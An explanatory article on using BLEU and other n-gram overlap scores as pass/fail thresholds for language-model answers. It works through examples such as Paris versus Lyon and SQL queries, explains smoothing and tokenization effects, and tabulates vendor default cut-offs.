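# BLEU and other n-gram overlap scores as acceptance thresholds for language-model answers

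## What it means to accept an answer by its overlap with a reference

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", measures how closely a text matches a reference text written or approved in advance as correct. It counts the words and short runs of words that the two texts share, and it goes from 0 to 1, with 1 for an identical text. Researchers at IBM published it in 2002 to compare machine translation systems. Toolkits for testing large language models now offer it as a way to accept or reject answers. A developer picks a minimum score, and any answer that reaches it counts as correct. The same toolkits offer other overlap scores, such as GLEU and ROUGE, which also count shared words or runs of words.

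An acceptance test of this kind has four parts: a reference answer, a score that compares the model's output (the candidate) with that reference, a cut-off, and a verdict of pass or fail. For example, OpenAI documents a "text similarity grader" whose settings include `input` (the candidate), `reference`, `evaluation_metric` and `pass_threshold`. BLEU is one of eleven options for the metric. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* lists the same four settings as required, and according to *Class EvalTextSimilarityGrader*, a page of documentation for OpenAI's Java library, a score equal to the threshold passes. The developer chooses the reference, the score and the cut-off, and the software then computes the verdict for each candidate.

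A model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and answers "The capital of France is Paris." The reference answer is "Paris is the capital of France," so the model is correct. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, uses this pair in its instructions to an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether an answer is correct) as the example of an answer that deserves 100 points out of 100. The pair's BLEU score is only 0.47, ignoring capitalization and counting the full stop as a token. The incorrect answer "Lyon is the capital of France." scores 0.81 because it differs from the reference by one word.

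The same thing happens with databases. Many companies use language models to turn questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. For "How many orders were worth more than 100 euros?" the reference query might be `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE amount > 100`. One candidate writes the condition as `100 < amount`, which gives the same result. Another uses `<` instead of `>` and counts the orders worth less than 100 euros.

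| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | yes | 0.47 | fail | fail |
| "Lyon is the capital of France." | no | 0.81 | pass | pass |
| `... WHERE 100 < amount` | yes | 0.72 | pass | fail |
| `... WHERE amount < 100` | no | 0.81 | pass | pass |

At a cut-off of 0.8, all four verdicts are wrong. These hand-picked cases show only that such errors can happen. Finding out how often they happen requires testing real models on real questions.

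### What BLEU was made for

In the 2002 paper *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed an automatic score for translations. Human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily and needed to know quickly which changes to keep. The score was meant to stand in for human judges between rounds of human evaluation, which is why its name includes the word "understudy". The team tested it on about 500 Chinese sentences from 40 news stories, each translated into English by three commercial systems and two people. BLEU ranked the five in the same order as human judges did.

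According to a footnote in the BLEU paper, BLEU "only needs to match human judgment when averaged over a test corpus", and scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgments. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" is penalized heavily if every reference reads "economy of East Asia". Over a large test set with several reference translators, such mismatches affect all systems about equally, so they cancel out when the systems are compared.

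The scores also depended on the number of reference translations. One of the two human translators scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. English-speaking judges rated this translator the best of the five being compared, yet both scores are well below the cut-offs of 0.5 or 0.7 that developers now apply to language models.

BLEU was soon used outside translation. Papineni and colleagues had suggested that it could be adapted to summarization and similar tasks, and *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) records its use for summaries, image captions and conversation. IBM's *BLEU evaluation metric* (2025), a help page for the company's AI governance software, also lists question answering and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents retrieved by a search. However, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of text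 metrics by Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), notes that BLEU was originally validated only for translation and ROUGE only for summarization, and that both validations compared whole systems rather than single texts.

### Ranking, monitoring and acceptance

People use overlap scores for three purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to rank systems by their average score on the same test set. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026), a study on keeping open-source software projects alive, is a careful example. It uses BLEU and ROUGE-L (a score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts) "solely for relative model selection", to find the best combination of model and prompt on a small labelled set.

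Monitoring means tracking one system's scores over time. If the average on a fixed test set was 0.42 last night and is 0.25 tonight, something has changed and an engineer should investigate, even if neither number means anything by itself. Both ranking and monitoring were routine in translation research by 2006, when Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn criticized workshops for often ranking systems by BLEU without confirming the order manually (*Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research*).

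Unlike the other uses of these scores, acceptance concerns a single output. An average can be reliable even when the individual scores are not, as the 2002 experiment shows. The IBM team split its test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences and scored each block separately. Two of the machine systems averaged 0.081 and 0.090, a gap of 0.009, but each system's score varied between blocks with a standard deviation of 0.020 or more. Over all 20 blocks, the gap was statistically significant (a paired t-statistic of 3.4, where 1.7 would have been enough). But if the differences follow a normal curve, these figures imply that a single block would have ranked the two systems in the wrong order roughly one time in five. An acceptance test scores only one output, so it lacks even the averaging within a block.

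Averaging also does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. If every reference answer is a bare name and every model replies in full sentences, all the scores drop. The ranking of the models may well stay the same, and a nightly chart will look steady, but a fixed cut-off will reject nearly every answer.

Acceptance therefore needs stronger evidence than ranking or monitoring, but there is less evidence to support it. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers and concluded that they support using BLEU for diagnostic evaluation of translation systems, but not for judging individual texts. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on measuring the uncertainty of language models, a field where researchers must first establish which answers are correct,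 and found that 19 still used overlap scores to do this. Of the 61 papers that relied on any automatic judge, only 14 checked it against human judgement.

### Where a reference exists

An overlap score requires a reference, so the test fits situations in which someone has prepared the answers. A team can run it on a few hundred questions with approved answers before a release, and again after each change to the model or its instructions, to catch answers that used to pass but now fail (a regression test). A developer can also use it to filter training data, by having a model generate many answers to questions with known solutions and keeping the ones that pass.

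Live questions usually have no reference answer. If an approved answer already existed, the system could usually just display it. Arif and Singh (2026) describe this problem for database assistants in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*. Users ask new questions all day and nobody has written reference queries for them, so tests that depend on references can only be used during development.

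References can still influence live answers indirectly. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) trained a small predictor that gives each answer a probability of being correct, so that a system can act on confident answers and send the rest to a person. The predictor needs no reference when it runs, but its training labels came from references. About 98% of the data came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, where an answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer or scored at least 0.8 on token F1, which measures single-word overlap. If that rule mislabels an answer, the predictor is trained on the wrong label.

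### Two kinds of error and two ways to measure them

To find out whether the verdicts are any good, someone has to establish correctness independently of the score. For free text this usually means asking people. For a database query it can mean running the candidate and the reference query and comparing the results. Suppose that people have checked 100 answers and found 60 correct and 40 wrong, and that an overlap test has passed 55 of them:

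| | Candidate is correct | Candidate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Score reaches the cut-off** | 45 correct acceptances | 10 false acceptances |
| **Score is below the cut-off** | 15 false rejections | 30 correct rejections |

A false rejection is a correct candidate that scores below the cut-off, like the Paris sentence above, and a false acceptance is a wrong candidate that scores at or above it, like the Lyon sentence. Raising the cut-off may reduce false acceptances and never adds any, but it usually causes more false rejections.

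In the table, the test and people agree on 75 of 100 answers, but some agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. People call 60% of the answers correct and the test passes 55%, so two unrelated sets of labels with these proportions would agree on 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51 of the answers. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

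Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when nearly all answers are right. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a test that passes every answer agrees with people 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. Alves and Vermeersch found something similar when they had a model rate its own answers. At a threshold of 0.5, almost every answer passed, and 82% of the passing answers were correct, compared with 80% of all answers.

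Human annotators do not agree perfectly with each other either. When Ilia and Aziz had two annotators label the same model answers, their agreement (kappa) was 0.88 for trivia questions and 0.75 for ambiguous ones. A test whose agreement with an annotator came near those figures would be about as good as a second annotator.

Kappa describes the verdicts at one cut-off, whereas AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the score before anyone has chosen a cut-off. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if three correct answers score 0.90, 0.72 and 0.47, and two wrong ones score 0.81 and 0.20, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in four of them, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

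AUROC can be high when kappa is low. If all correct answers score between 0.30 and 0.45 and all wrong ones below 0.20, AUROC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 rejects every answer and kappa is 0. A cut-off between 0.20 and 0.30 fixes this. A low AUROC is harder to fix because AUROC depends on how the score orders the answers. As Alves and Vermeersch point out, neither rescaling the score nor moving the cut-off changes that order.

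### When such a test is valid

Reiter compares BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as judging an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in the blood instead of by whether patients live longer or better. A surrogate is useful if studies have shown that it predicts the outcome that matters. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which applies the theory of psychological and educational testing to text metrics, ties validity to the conclusions drawn from a score. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) calls for proof of validity for the specific claim and use. By this standard, an overlap test is valid if it accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones often enough for the decision at hand.

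The results in the table might be good enough for one decision and useless for another. Of the 55 accepted answers, 10 (18%) are wrong. That error rate might be acceptable to a developer who wants a rough first filter for training data, but not to a bank that uses the accepted queries to prepare its accounts. For a team that reads every rejected answer by hand, the 15 correct answers among the 45 rejected matter more, because a third of the reading is wasted.

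*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) warns that suitable cut-offs may vary by model and dataset, for instance because some references are very brief and some models are wordy. Even if the cut-off and error rates stay the same, how far a verdict can be trusted depends on how often the model is correct. The test in the table rejects a quarter of the correct answers and accepts a quarter of the wrong ones. If the model improves until 90 of 100 answers are correct, the test will accept about 70 answers, of which two or three are wrong. It will reject about 30, of which 22 or 23 are correct, so a team that reviews the rejections will spend three quarters of its time on correct answers.

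## How BLEU turns two texts into a number

To compute BLEU, a program splits both texts into tokens and checks which of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) also occur in the reference. It does this for single tokens and for runs of two, three and four, averages the four results, and lowers the score if the candidate is shorter than the reference. In the notation of Papineni and colleagues, the formula is

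BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

where pₙ is the precision for runs of n tokens, the weights wₙ are all 1/4, and BP is the brevity penalty. With equal weights this is the same as

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

### The parts of the formula

Tokens are usually words and punctuation marks, but programs split text differently, so "France." at the end of a sentence can be one token or two. Before counting, the IBM team changed the text only by converting it all to lower case.

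The precision p₁ is the share of the candidate's tokens that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-token runs that do, and so on. These n-grams can occur anywhere in the reference. BLEU also clips the counts, so an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues illustrate this with the candidate "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat." All seven tokens occur in the reference, but "the" occurs there only twice, so p₁ is 2/7 instead of 7/7.

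Precision for runs of n words falls steeply as n grows, because a longer run has more places for a mismatch. The single-word precision would therefore outweigh the others in an ordinary average, so the IBM team averaged the logarithms, which gives the geometric mean. They stopped at runs of four words because the scores then agreed best with their English-speaking judges, although stopping at three or five worked about as well.

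Precision alone would reward very short candidates. The candidate "of the" can have perfect precision for both single words and pairs. The usual remedy is to also measure recall, the share of the reference that appears in the candidate. Papineni and colleagues decided against this because BLEU allows several references, and a good translation uses the wording of only one. If the references are "I always do," "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do," then "I always invariably perpetually do" has better recall than "I always do."

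BLEU uses a brevity penalty (BP) in place of recall. If the candidate has c tokens and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. A candidate half as long as the reference has its score multiplied by about 0.37. BLEU has no separate penalty for long candidates because each extra unmatched token already lowers the precision.

### Paris and Lyon, worked out

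In this example, all text is lower-cased and the full stop counts as a token. The earlier reference, "Paris is the capital of France.", has seven tokens. The correct answer "The capital of France is Paris." and the wrong answer "Lyon is the capital of France." also have seven, so the brevity penalty is 1 for both. Each text contains six pairs of adjacent tokens, five runs of three and four runs of four.

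| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." (correct) | 7/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.47 |
| "Lyon is the capital of France." (wrong) | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0.81 |

The correct answer contains every token of the reference, but only three of its six token pairs occur there: "the capital," "capital of" and "of france." The only four-token sequence it shares with the reference is "the capital of france." Its four precisions multiply to 0.05, and the fourth root of 0.05 is 0.47. In the wrong answer, only the n-grams that begin with "lyon" don't match, one of each length. Its precisions multiply to 3/7, and the fourth root of 3/7 is 0.81.

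Two things changed between these candidates, the name of the city and the order of the words. Scoring all four combinations against the same reference separates the two effects:

| | Names Paris | Names Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| "… is the capital of France." | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| "The capital of France is …" | 0.47 | 0.45 |

In this example, the score mostly measures phrasing. Rearranging a correct sentence lowers it by 0.53, while naming the wrong city lowers it by 0.19 if the sentence follows the wording of the reference and by only 0.02 if it does not.

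The bare answer "Paris" is also correct. It has one token and the reference has seven, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 7), or 0.0025, and the score is almost zero whatever the precisions are. The score is also low when the lengths are reversed. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris.", only one of the answer's seven tokens matches, and none of its longer runs do. Even with an adjustment that replaces each zero count with 0.1, the score is 0.03.

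### Zero counts and smoothing

BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions, which multiplies them, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Papineni and colleagues expected a zero to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size, where some sentence almost always shares a run of four tokens with its reference. It happens easily when a single sentence is scored. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric*, a help page for its translation service, uses the reference "The NASA Opportunity rover is battling a massive dust storm on Mars." The candidate "A NASA rover is fighting a massive storm on Mars." scores 0.27. The candidate "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on Mars." shares no run of four tokens with the reference, so it scores 0 even though 8 of its 11 tokens match.

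Smoothing replaces the zero with a small positive number. Chen and Cherry (2014) compared seven ways of doing this in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. The simplest replaces a zero count with a small constant. Another adds 1 to the number of matches and to the total for every n above 1, which changes scores even when nothing is zero. A third, from the official software of the US standards institute NIST, counts the first zero as 1/2, the next as 1/4, and so on.

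The choice of smoothing can greatly change a short answer's score. Suppose a model misspells one word and writes "Paris is the capitol of France." The misspelled token is the fourth of seven, so every run of four tokens contains it and p₄ is zero. The answer scores 0 without smoothing, 0.27 if 0.1 replaces the zero count, 0.41 with the NIST method, and just under 0.50 with the add-one method. All four scores are far below the 0.81 for Lyon.

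Chen and Cherry tested the smoothing methods on translations for which people had judged which of two versions of a sentence was better. Their correlation coefficients imply that, for translations into English, unsmoothed BLEU agreed with the human preference in about 58% of comparisons and the best smoothing method in about 62%. Guessing would give 50%. Ties counted as half right, so some of the gain may come from separating sentences that had all scored 0 without smoothing. Even with smoothing, BLEU is a weak guide to the quality of single sentences.

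Chen and Cherry also chose the constant of 0.1 in this study, because it ranked translations well on a development set. That doesn't show that the resulting scores are meaningful on an absolute scale. NLTK, a widely used Python library for language processing, adopted 0.1 as the default constant for this method, but it applies no smoothing unless the user asks for it (Lee, Li and colleagues, *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*). Microsoft's evaluation library for .NET uses another of the seven methods, which gives shorter candidates smaller substitute counts (*BLEUEvaluator.cs*). Two programs that both report "BLEU" can therefore give the same answer different scores.

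### Tokens and capital letters

The Paris example used lower-cased text. Google Cloud, unlike the IBM team, describes BLEU as case-sensitive. If the program keeps capital letters, "The" at the start of the correct answer no longer matches "the" in the reference. The two texts then no longer share a run of four, and the score drops from 0.47 to 0, or to 0.19 if 0.1 replaces the zero count.

If the program also splits the text only at spaces, full stops stay attached to words, so "Paris." no longer matches "Paris" and "France" no longer matches "France." Each sentence has six tokens. Three of the candidate's tokens match ("capital," "of" and "is"), along with one pair ("capital of") and nothing longer. With 0.1 in place of the two zero counts, the precisions are 3/6, 1/5, 0.1/4 and 0.1/3, and the score is about 0.10, compared with 0.47 earlier for the same sentences. The Lyon answer, whose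 words are in the same positions as in the reference, still scores 0.76 under these settings.

Such choices matter much less for whole test sets. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one translation system's output in twelve language directions, using several common ways of preparing the text. The scores differed by about 0.01 on average and by at most 0.018. Post considered even these differences serious because they exceeded the improvements many papers reported for new methods.

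The scores of individual texts can shift by ten times as much or more. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) compares two sequences of glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as `HAMBURG1*`. The pair scores 0.26 with the default tokenizer of a standard program and 0.10 without it, because the default tokenizer splits off the asterisks as separate tokens, which then match each other. In *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), a study of automatically written comments for program code, changing the tokenization moves one example's score by more than 0.15 in one version of BLEU and by nearly 0.40 in another.

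Post's remedy was a program called SacreBLEU, which does the tokenizing itself and prints a short line with the settings: the treatment of capital letters, the number of references, the smoothing method, the tokenizer and the program version. A cut-off such as "BLEU of at least 0.7" does not define a test until someone has fixed these settings.

### How long the n-grams are

Many current papers on language models compute BLEU only on sequences shorter than four tokens. *Choosing How to Remember* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, reports BLEU-1, which uses only single words. *MemPrivacy* (2026), on a similar subject, reports BLEU-1 and BLEU-2, which uses single words and pairs. The documentation of NeuralTrust's testing toolkit, which also uses the Paris pair, lists single words as the default but sets the length to four in its example.

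Shorter n-grams give higher scores. A worked example in the NLTK code, a long sentence with three references, scores 0.75 with n-grams of up to two tokens, 0.62 with up to three, 0.50 with up to four and 0.39 with up to five. A developer who kept a cut-off of 0.7 but reduced the maximum length from four to two would accept this sentence instead of rejecting it.

For the Paris pair, single-word BLEU is 7/7, or 1.0, for the correct answer and 6/7, or 0.86, for the wrong one, so both pass a threshold of 0.7. A threshold of 0.9 would separate them, but single-word BLEU ignores word order, so the nonsensical "France is the capital of Paris." also scores 1.0. Counting runs of up to four tokens does not solve this problem, because that sentence and the correct answer then both score 0.47.

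| Settings | Paris (correct) | Lyon (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case, separate full stop, up to 4 tokens | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| The same, but with capitals kept and 0.1 for zero counts | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Capitals kept, split at spaces only, 0.1 for zero counts | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Lower case, separate full stop, up to 2 tokens | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Lower case, separate full stop, single words | 1.00 | 0.86 |

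Even the written definition of the brevity penalty varies. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (2025), a study of questions about building codes, gives it as the candidate's length divided by the reference's. Under that formula, a candidate half as long as the reference would keep 50% of its score, compared with 37% under the original exponential penalty, and a candidate one-seventh as long would keep 14% instead of 0.25%. However, the study used NLTK's function, which applies the exponential penalty.

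### Synonyms, key words and negation

BLEU compares strings of characters, so a synonym scores no higher than an unrelated word. Scott Lee (2018), in *Natural Language Generation for Electronic Health Records*, gives an example from emergency departments, where staff may write "hbp" for "high blood pressure." The two mean the same thing but share no n-grams, so any score based on n-grams is zero.

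All tokens also have the same weight. Google Cloud notes that dropping a word like "a" lowers the score as much as replacing "NASA" with "ESA." The position of the changed word does matter, because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to more n-grams than one at the edge. This is why the misspelled "capitol" lowered the score so much more than "Lyon" did. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris." and the model answers "The capital of France is Lyon.", the wrong city is the next-to-last token and breaks two pairs instead of one. The score is 0.64, which fails a cut-off of 0.7, although the same mistake passes when the city comes first.

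Negation is similar, since a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Against the original reference, "Paris is not the capital of France." scores 0.59, while "Paris is the capital city of France." scores 0.50. Both insert one word, but BLEU deducts more for the harmless "city" because it is closer to the middle of the sentence.

A single wrong word lowers the score less in a longer text. An answer that copies a reference of 20 different tokens but inserts "not" in the middle scores 0.87. A long answer that follows the reference closely can therefore pass any of the usual cut-offs even if one word makes it incorrect.

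### Short texts and whole test sets

A seven-token candidate contains only four 4-grams, so p₄ can be only 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, and changing one word can move it from 1 to 0. In longer texts, each n-gram is a smaller part of the total. One example in the NLTK code has the candidate "he read the book because he was interested in world history" and a reference that swaps the two halves around "because." The candidate has 11 tokens and scores 0.74. The Paris answer has a similar swap but only seven tokens, and it scores 0.47. At a cut-off of 0.7, only the longer sentence passes.

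The formula doesn't work properly for answers shorter than four tokens, because they contain no runs of four to count. If the reference and the model's answer are both "Paris," one would expect a score of 1. But NLTK counts zero matches out of one for each of the missing longer n-gram lengths, so the score is practically 0 without smoothing and 0.18 with the smoothing constant of 0.1. The `auto_reweigh` option fixes this by using only as many n-gram lengths as the answer has tokens, but it is off by default.

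These problems mattered little for the original BLEU, because it was a corpus-level score. The program sums the matches and the totals over all sentences before dividing, so a sentence without a shared run of four words just adds nothing to the count of four-word matches. For example, the "capitol" and "Lyon" sentences from above score 0 and 0.81 without smoothing, which averages 0.40. Pooling their counts as a two-sentence test set gives precisions of 12/14, 9/12, 6/10 and 3/8, and a score of 0.62.

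Papineni and colleagues also computed the brevity penalty from the total lengths over the whole test set, because a sentence-by-sentence penalty would punish length deviations in short sentences harshly. If a test set has 100 references of seven tokens each, and a model answers "Paris" once and gives seven-token answers to the other 99 questions, the penalty is 0.99 for the whole set and 0.0025 for the "Paris" answer alone.

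Pooling gives more weight to longer sentences. In the NLTK code, a candidate of 18 tokens scores 0.50 and the shorter one about world history scores 0.74. Their average is 0.62, but the pooled score is 0.59, closer to the longer candidate's score. However, Chen and Cherry ranked translation systems by averaged sentence scores, weighted by reference length, and found that these averages matched human judgments slightly better than pooled BLEU did. Almost any smoothing method worked for this.

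### More than one reference

With several references, an n-gram earns credit if it occurs in any of them, and clipping uses the highest count found in a single reference. The brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the candidate. Adding references can never lower the precisions, so the score nearly always stays the same or rises. (It can fall slightly if the new reference is closer in length but longer than the candidate.)

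If a developer adds "The capital of France is Paris." as a second reference, the correct answer's score rises from 0.47 to 1.0, while the Lyon answer's score stays at 0.81. This fixes the false rejection but not the false acceptance. Adding references also helps only with wordings that someone thought of in advance. BLEU can combine matches from different references, so it may give a candidate credit for fragments that do not belong together.

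The effect of adding references is smaller in examples not chosen to illustrate it, but still large enough to change whether an answer is accepted. The 18-token candidate in the NLTK code scores 0.41 with one reference and 0.50 with three. Post reports that adding a second reference raised an English-Finnish translation system's score over a whole test set from 0.22 to 0.25.

One reference per sentence may be enough to rank systems. The IBM team chose one of their four translators at random for each news story, and the five systems kept their order. They concluded that a large test set with single references could work as long as the references did not all come from the same translator.

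### GLEU and ROUGE-L

Researchers at Google introduced GLEU to score single sentences as a reward when training a translation model (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, 2016). It pools all n-grams of one to four tokens and counts the matches. Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the candidate, recall is the number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the reference, and GLEU is the smaller of the two. GLEU does not use a geometric mean, so having no matching four-token n-gram does not make the score zero. It has no brevity penalty because recall already penalizes short candidates. The correct Paris sentence has 13 matches out of 22 and scores 0.59, while the Lyon sentence has 18 and scores 0.82.

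An unrelated score for grammar correction is also called GLEU. *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that this score takes the uncorrected sentence into account as well and penalizes errors the system left in place. Microsoft's .NET library implements Google's version, according to the source file *GLEUAlgorithm.cs*.

ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of tokens shared by the two texts, which may have gaps, instead of n-grams. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the candidate, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. ROUGE-L combines the two, usually as their harmonic mean. For the correct Paris sentence, the longest shared sequence is "the capital of france" plus the full stop, five tokens out of seven, which gives a score of 0.71. If the program removes punctuation first, the sequence is four tokens out of six, the score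 drops to 0.67, and the answer no longer passes a threshold of 0.7.

The table below compares the scores for five answers to the same question. The reference is again "Paris is the capital of France.", lowercased and with the full stop counted as a token.

| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU | BLEU-1 | GLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | yes | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
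| "Paris" | yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| "Lyon is the capital of France." | no | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| "Paris is not the capital of France." | no | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| "France is the capital of Paris." | no | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

In every column, at least one wrong answer scores as high as the higher-scoring of the two correct answers, and the one-word answer "Paris" scores lowest. For each of these scores, any cut-off low enough to accept a correct answer from this list would also accept a wrong one.

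## Where cut-offs such as 0.7 come from

Companies that offer BLEU as a pass-or-fail test set very different cut-offs. The default is 0.5 in both *BLEUEvaluator Class*, part of Microsoft's .NET developer documentation, and *Textual similarity evaluators*, a help page for Microsoft's Foundry platform. The example code in an older version of that page, *Textual similarity evaluators (classic)*, uses 0.3. NeuralTrust's TrustTest toolkit defaults to 0.7, and IBM sets a minimum of 0.8 in its watsonx.governance software. *Deterministic metrics*, in the manual for the testing tool Promptfoo, lists a default of 0.5 and shows how to change it to 0.7. A sample test from Openlayer, a testing platform, requires a mean BLEU-1 above 0.6.

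| Tool | BLEU cut-off | Tasks the documentation names |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft .NET evaluator | 0.5 (default) | machine translation, text generation |
| Microsoft Foundry | 0.5 (default) | machine translation, fixed-answer retrieval, benchmarking |
| Microsoft Foundry (classic) | 0.3 (example) | a question about Marie Curie's birthplace |
| NeuralTrust TrustTest | 0.7 (default) | machine translation, text generation, comparing models |
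| IBM watsonx.governance | 0.8 (lower limit) | summarization, content generation, question answering, retrieval-augmented generation |
| Promptfoo | 0.5 (default), 0.7 (example) | translation, factual generation, concise outputs |
| Openlayer | 0.6 (example, mean BLEU-1) | translation, summarization, other text generation |

None of these companies gives a reason for its number. IBM describes BLEU as comparing machine translations with reference translations, but its four tasks don't include translation. The numbers also apply to different things. Openlayer's sample test uses the average over a dataset, which is closer to monitoring than to acceptance. IBM evaluates prompt templates (reusable instructions to a model), so its limit may also apply to a whole test set.

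Microsoft Foundry's default thresholds look like midpoints. They are 0.5 for BLEU, GLEU, ROUGE, single-word F1 and METEOR (an overlap score that also matches synonyms and word stems), and 3 for its LLM judge, which rates similarity from 1 to 5. Promptfoo's defaults are 0.75 for ROUGE and 0.5 for both BLEU and GLEU, although it recommends GLEU over BLEU for single answers because BLEU can mislead on short sentences.

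### Correct answers that fail in the documentation

NeuralTrust's example code applies a cut-off of 0.7 to the Paris pair. The correct answer scores 0.47, or 0.56 if the program removes the full stop, so it fails in both cases.

Microsoft's sample data for Foundry includes a similar pair, "Paris is the largest city in France." and "The largest city in France is Paris." This pair scores 0.58 if the program ignores capital letters and 0.40 if it doesn't, so capitalization decides whether it passes the default of 0.5. The other sample answer defines machine learning as a subset of AI that lets systems learn from data, while the reference calls it an AI technique where computers learn patterns from data. The two share no run of four tokens, so the answer scores 0 without smoothing. With the smoothing methods described earlier, it scores at most 0.23, which is below every cut-off in the table.

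The older Foundry page shows one answer's scores on different metrics. The question is whether Marie Curie was born in Paris, and the reference is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." The model answers, "According to wikipedia, Marie Curie was not born in Paris but in Warsaw." The table compares Microsoft's published scores for this correct answer with scores calculated in the same way for a wrong one, "Marie Curie was born in Paris."

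| Score | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Cut-off in Microsoft's example | Default cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| GLEU | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Single-word F1 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| METEOR | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With the cut-offs in the example code, the correct answer passes on GLEU, F1 and ROUGE-L and fails on BLEU and METEOR. At the default cut-off of 0.5, it passes on METEOR, F1 and ROUGE-L and fails on BLEU and GLEU. The wrong answer passes all five tests at the default. The correct answer scores higher than the wrong one only on METEOR, and only by 0.02. Microsoft's LLM judge gives the correct answer 4 out of 5, which is a pass.

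A cut-off like 0.5 therefore means different things for different overlap scores. A developer who switches from BLEU to METEOR and keeps the same cut-off has a much more lenient test for this answer.

### Scales for interpreting translation scores

The idea that a particular BLEU score is "good" comes from machine translation. In *Evaluating the Output of Machine Translation Systems*, a tutorial for people who buy or build such systems, Lavie (2010) offered a simple guide: scores over 30 out of 100 (0.3 as a decimal) generally reflect understandable translations, and scores over 50 (0.5) generally reflect good and fluent ones.

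Alongside this guide, Lavie warned that BLEU scores are not fully comparable between languages, or even between test sets in the same language, and that they do not measure the share of sentences a system translated acceptably. Lavie also cautioned that scores for individual sentences are often unreliable, and predicted that a metric developed for one purpose was "likely to be used for other unintended purposes."

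A few months later, Koehn (2011), who had spent six years running evaluation campaigns for translation systems, rejected such interpretations altogether in *What is a Better Translation?*: "Nobody knows what a BLEU score of 30% means." The score depends on the language pair, the subject, the number of references and how the program splits the text. When researchers scored human translations against other human translations, they scored barely higher than machine translations, if at all, even though the human translations were better.

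Google Cloud now publishes a more detailed scale with seven bands. Its color chart is labeled "General interpretability of scale," the same words Lavie used, so the scale probably comes from that tutorial. Google calls it a rough guideline and warns on the same page that BLEU performs poorly on individual sentences. The right-hand column below shows why the warning matters.

| BLEU (%) | Google's interpretation | A text with such a score |
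|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | Almost useless | "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on Mars." (0, Google's own example) |
| 10–19 | Hard to get the gist | The correct answer about Marie Curie (16) |
| 20–29 | Gist clear, significant grammatical errors | "A NASA rover is fighting a massive storm on Mars." (27, Google's own example) |
| 30–40 | Understandable to good | The best-rated human translator in the 2002 BLEU study, with four references (35) |
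| 40–50 | High quality | "The capital of France is Paris." (47) |
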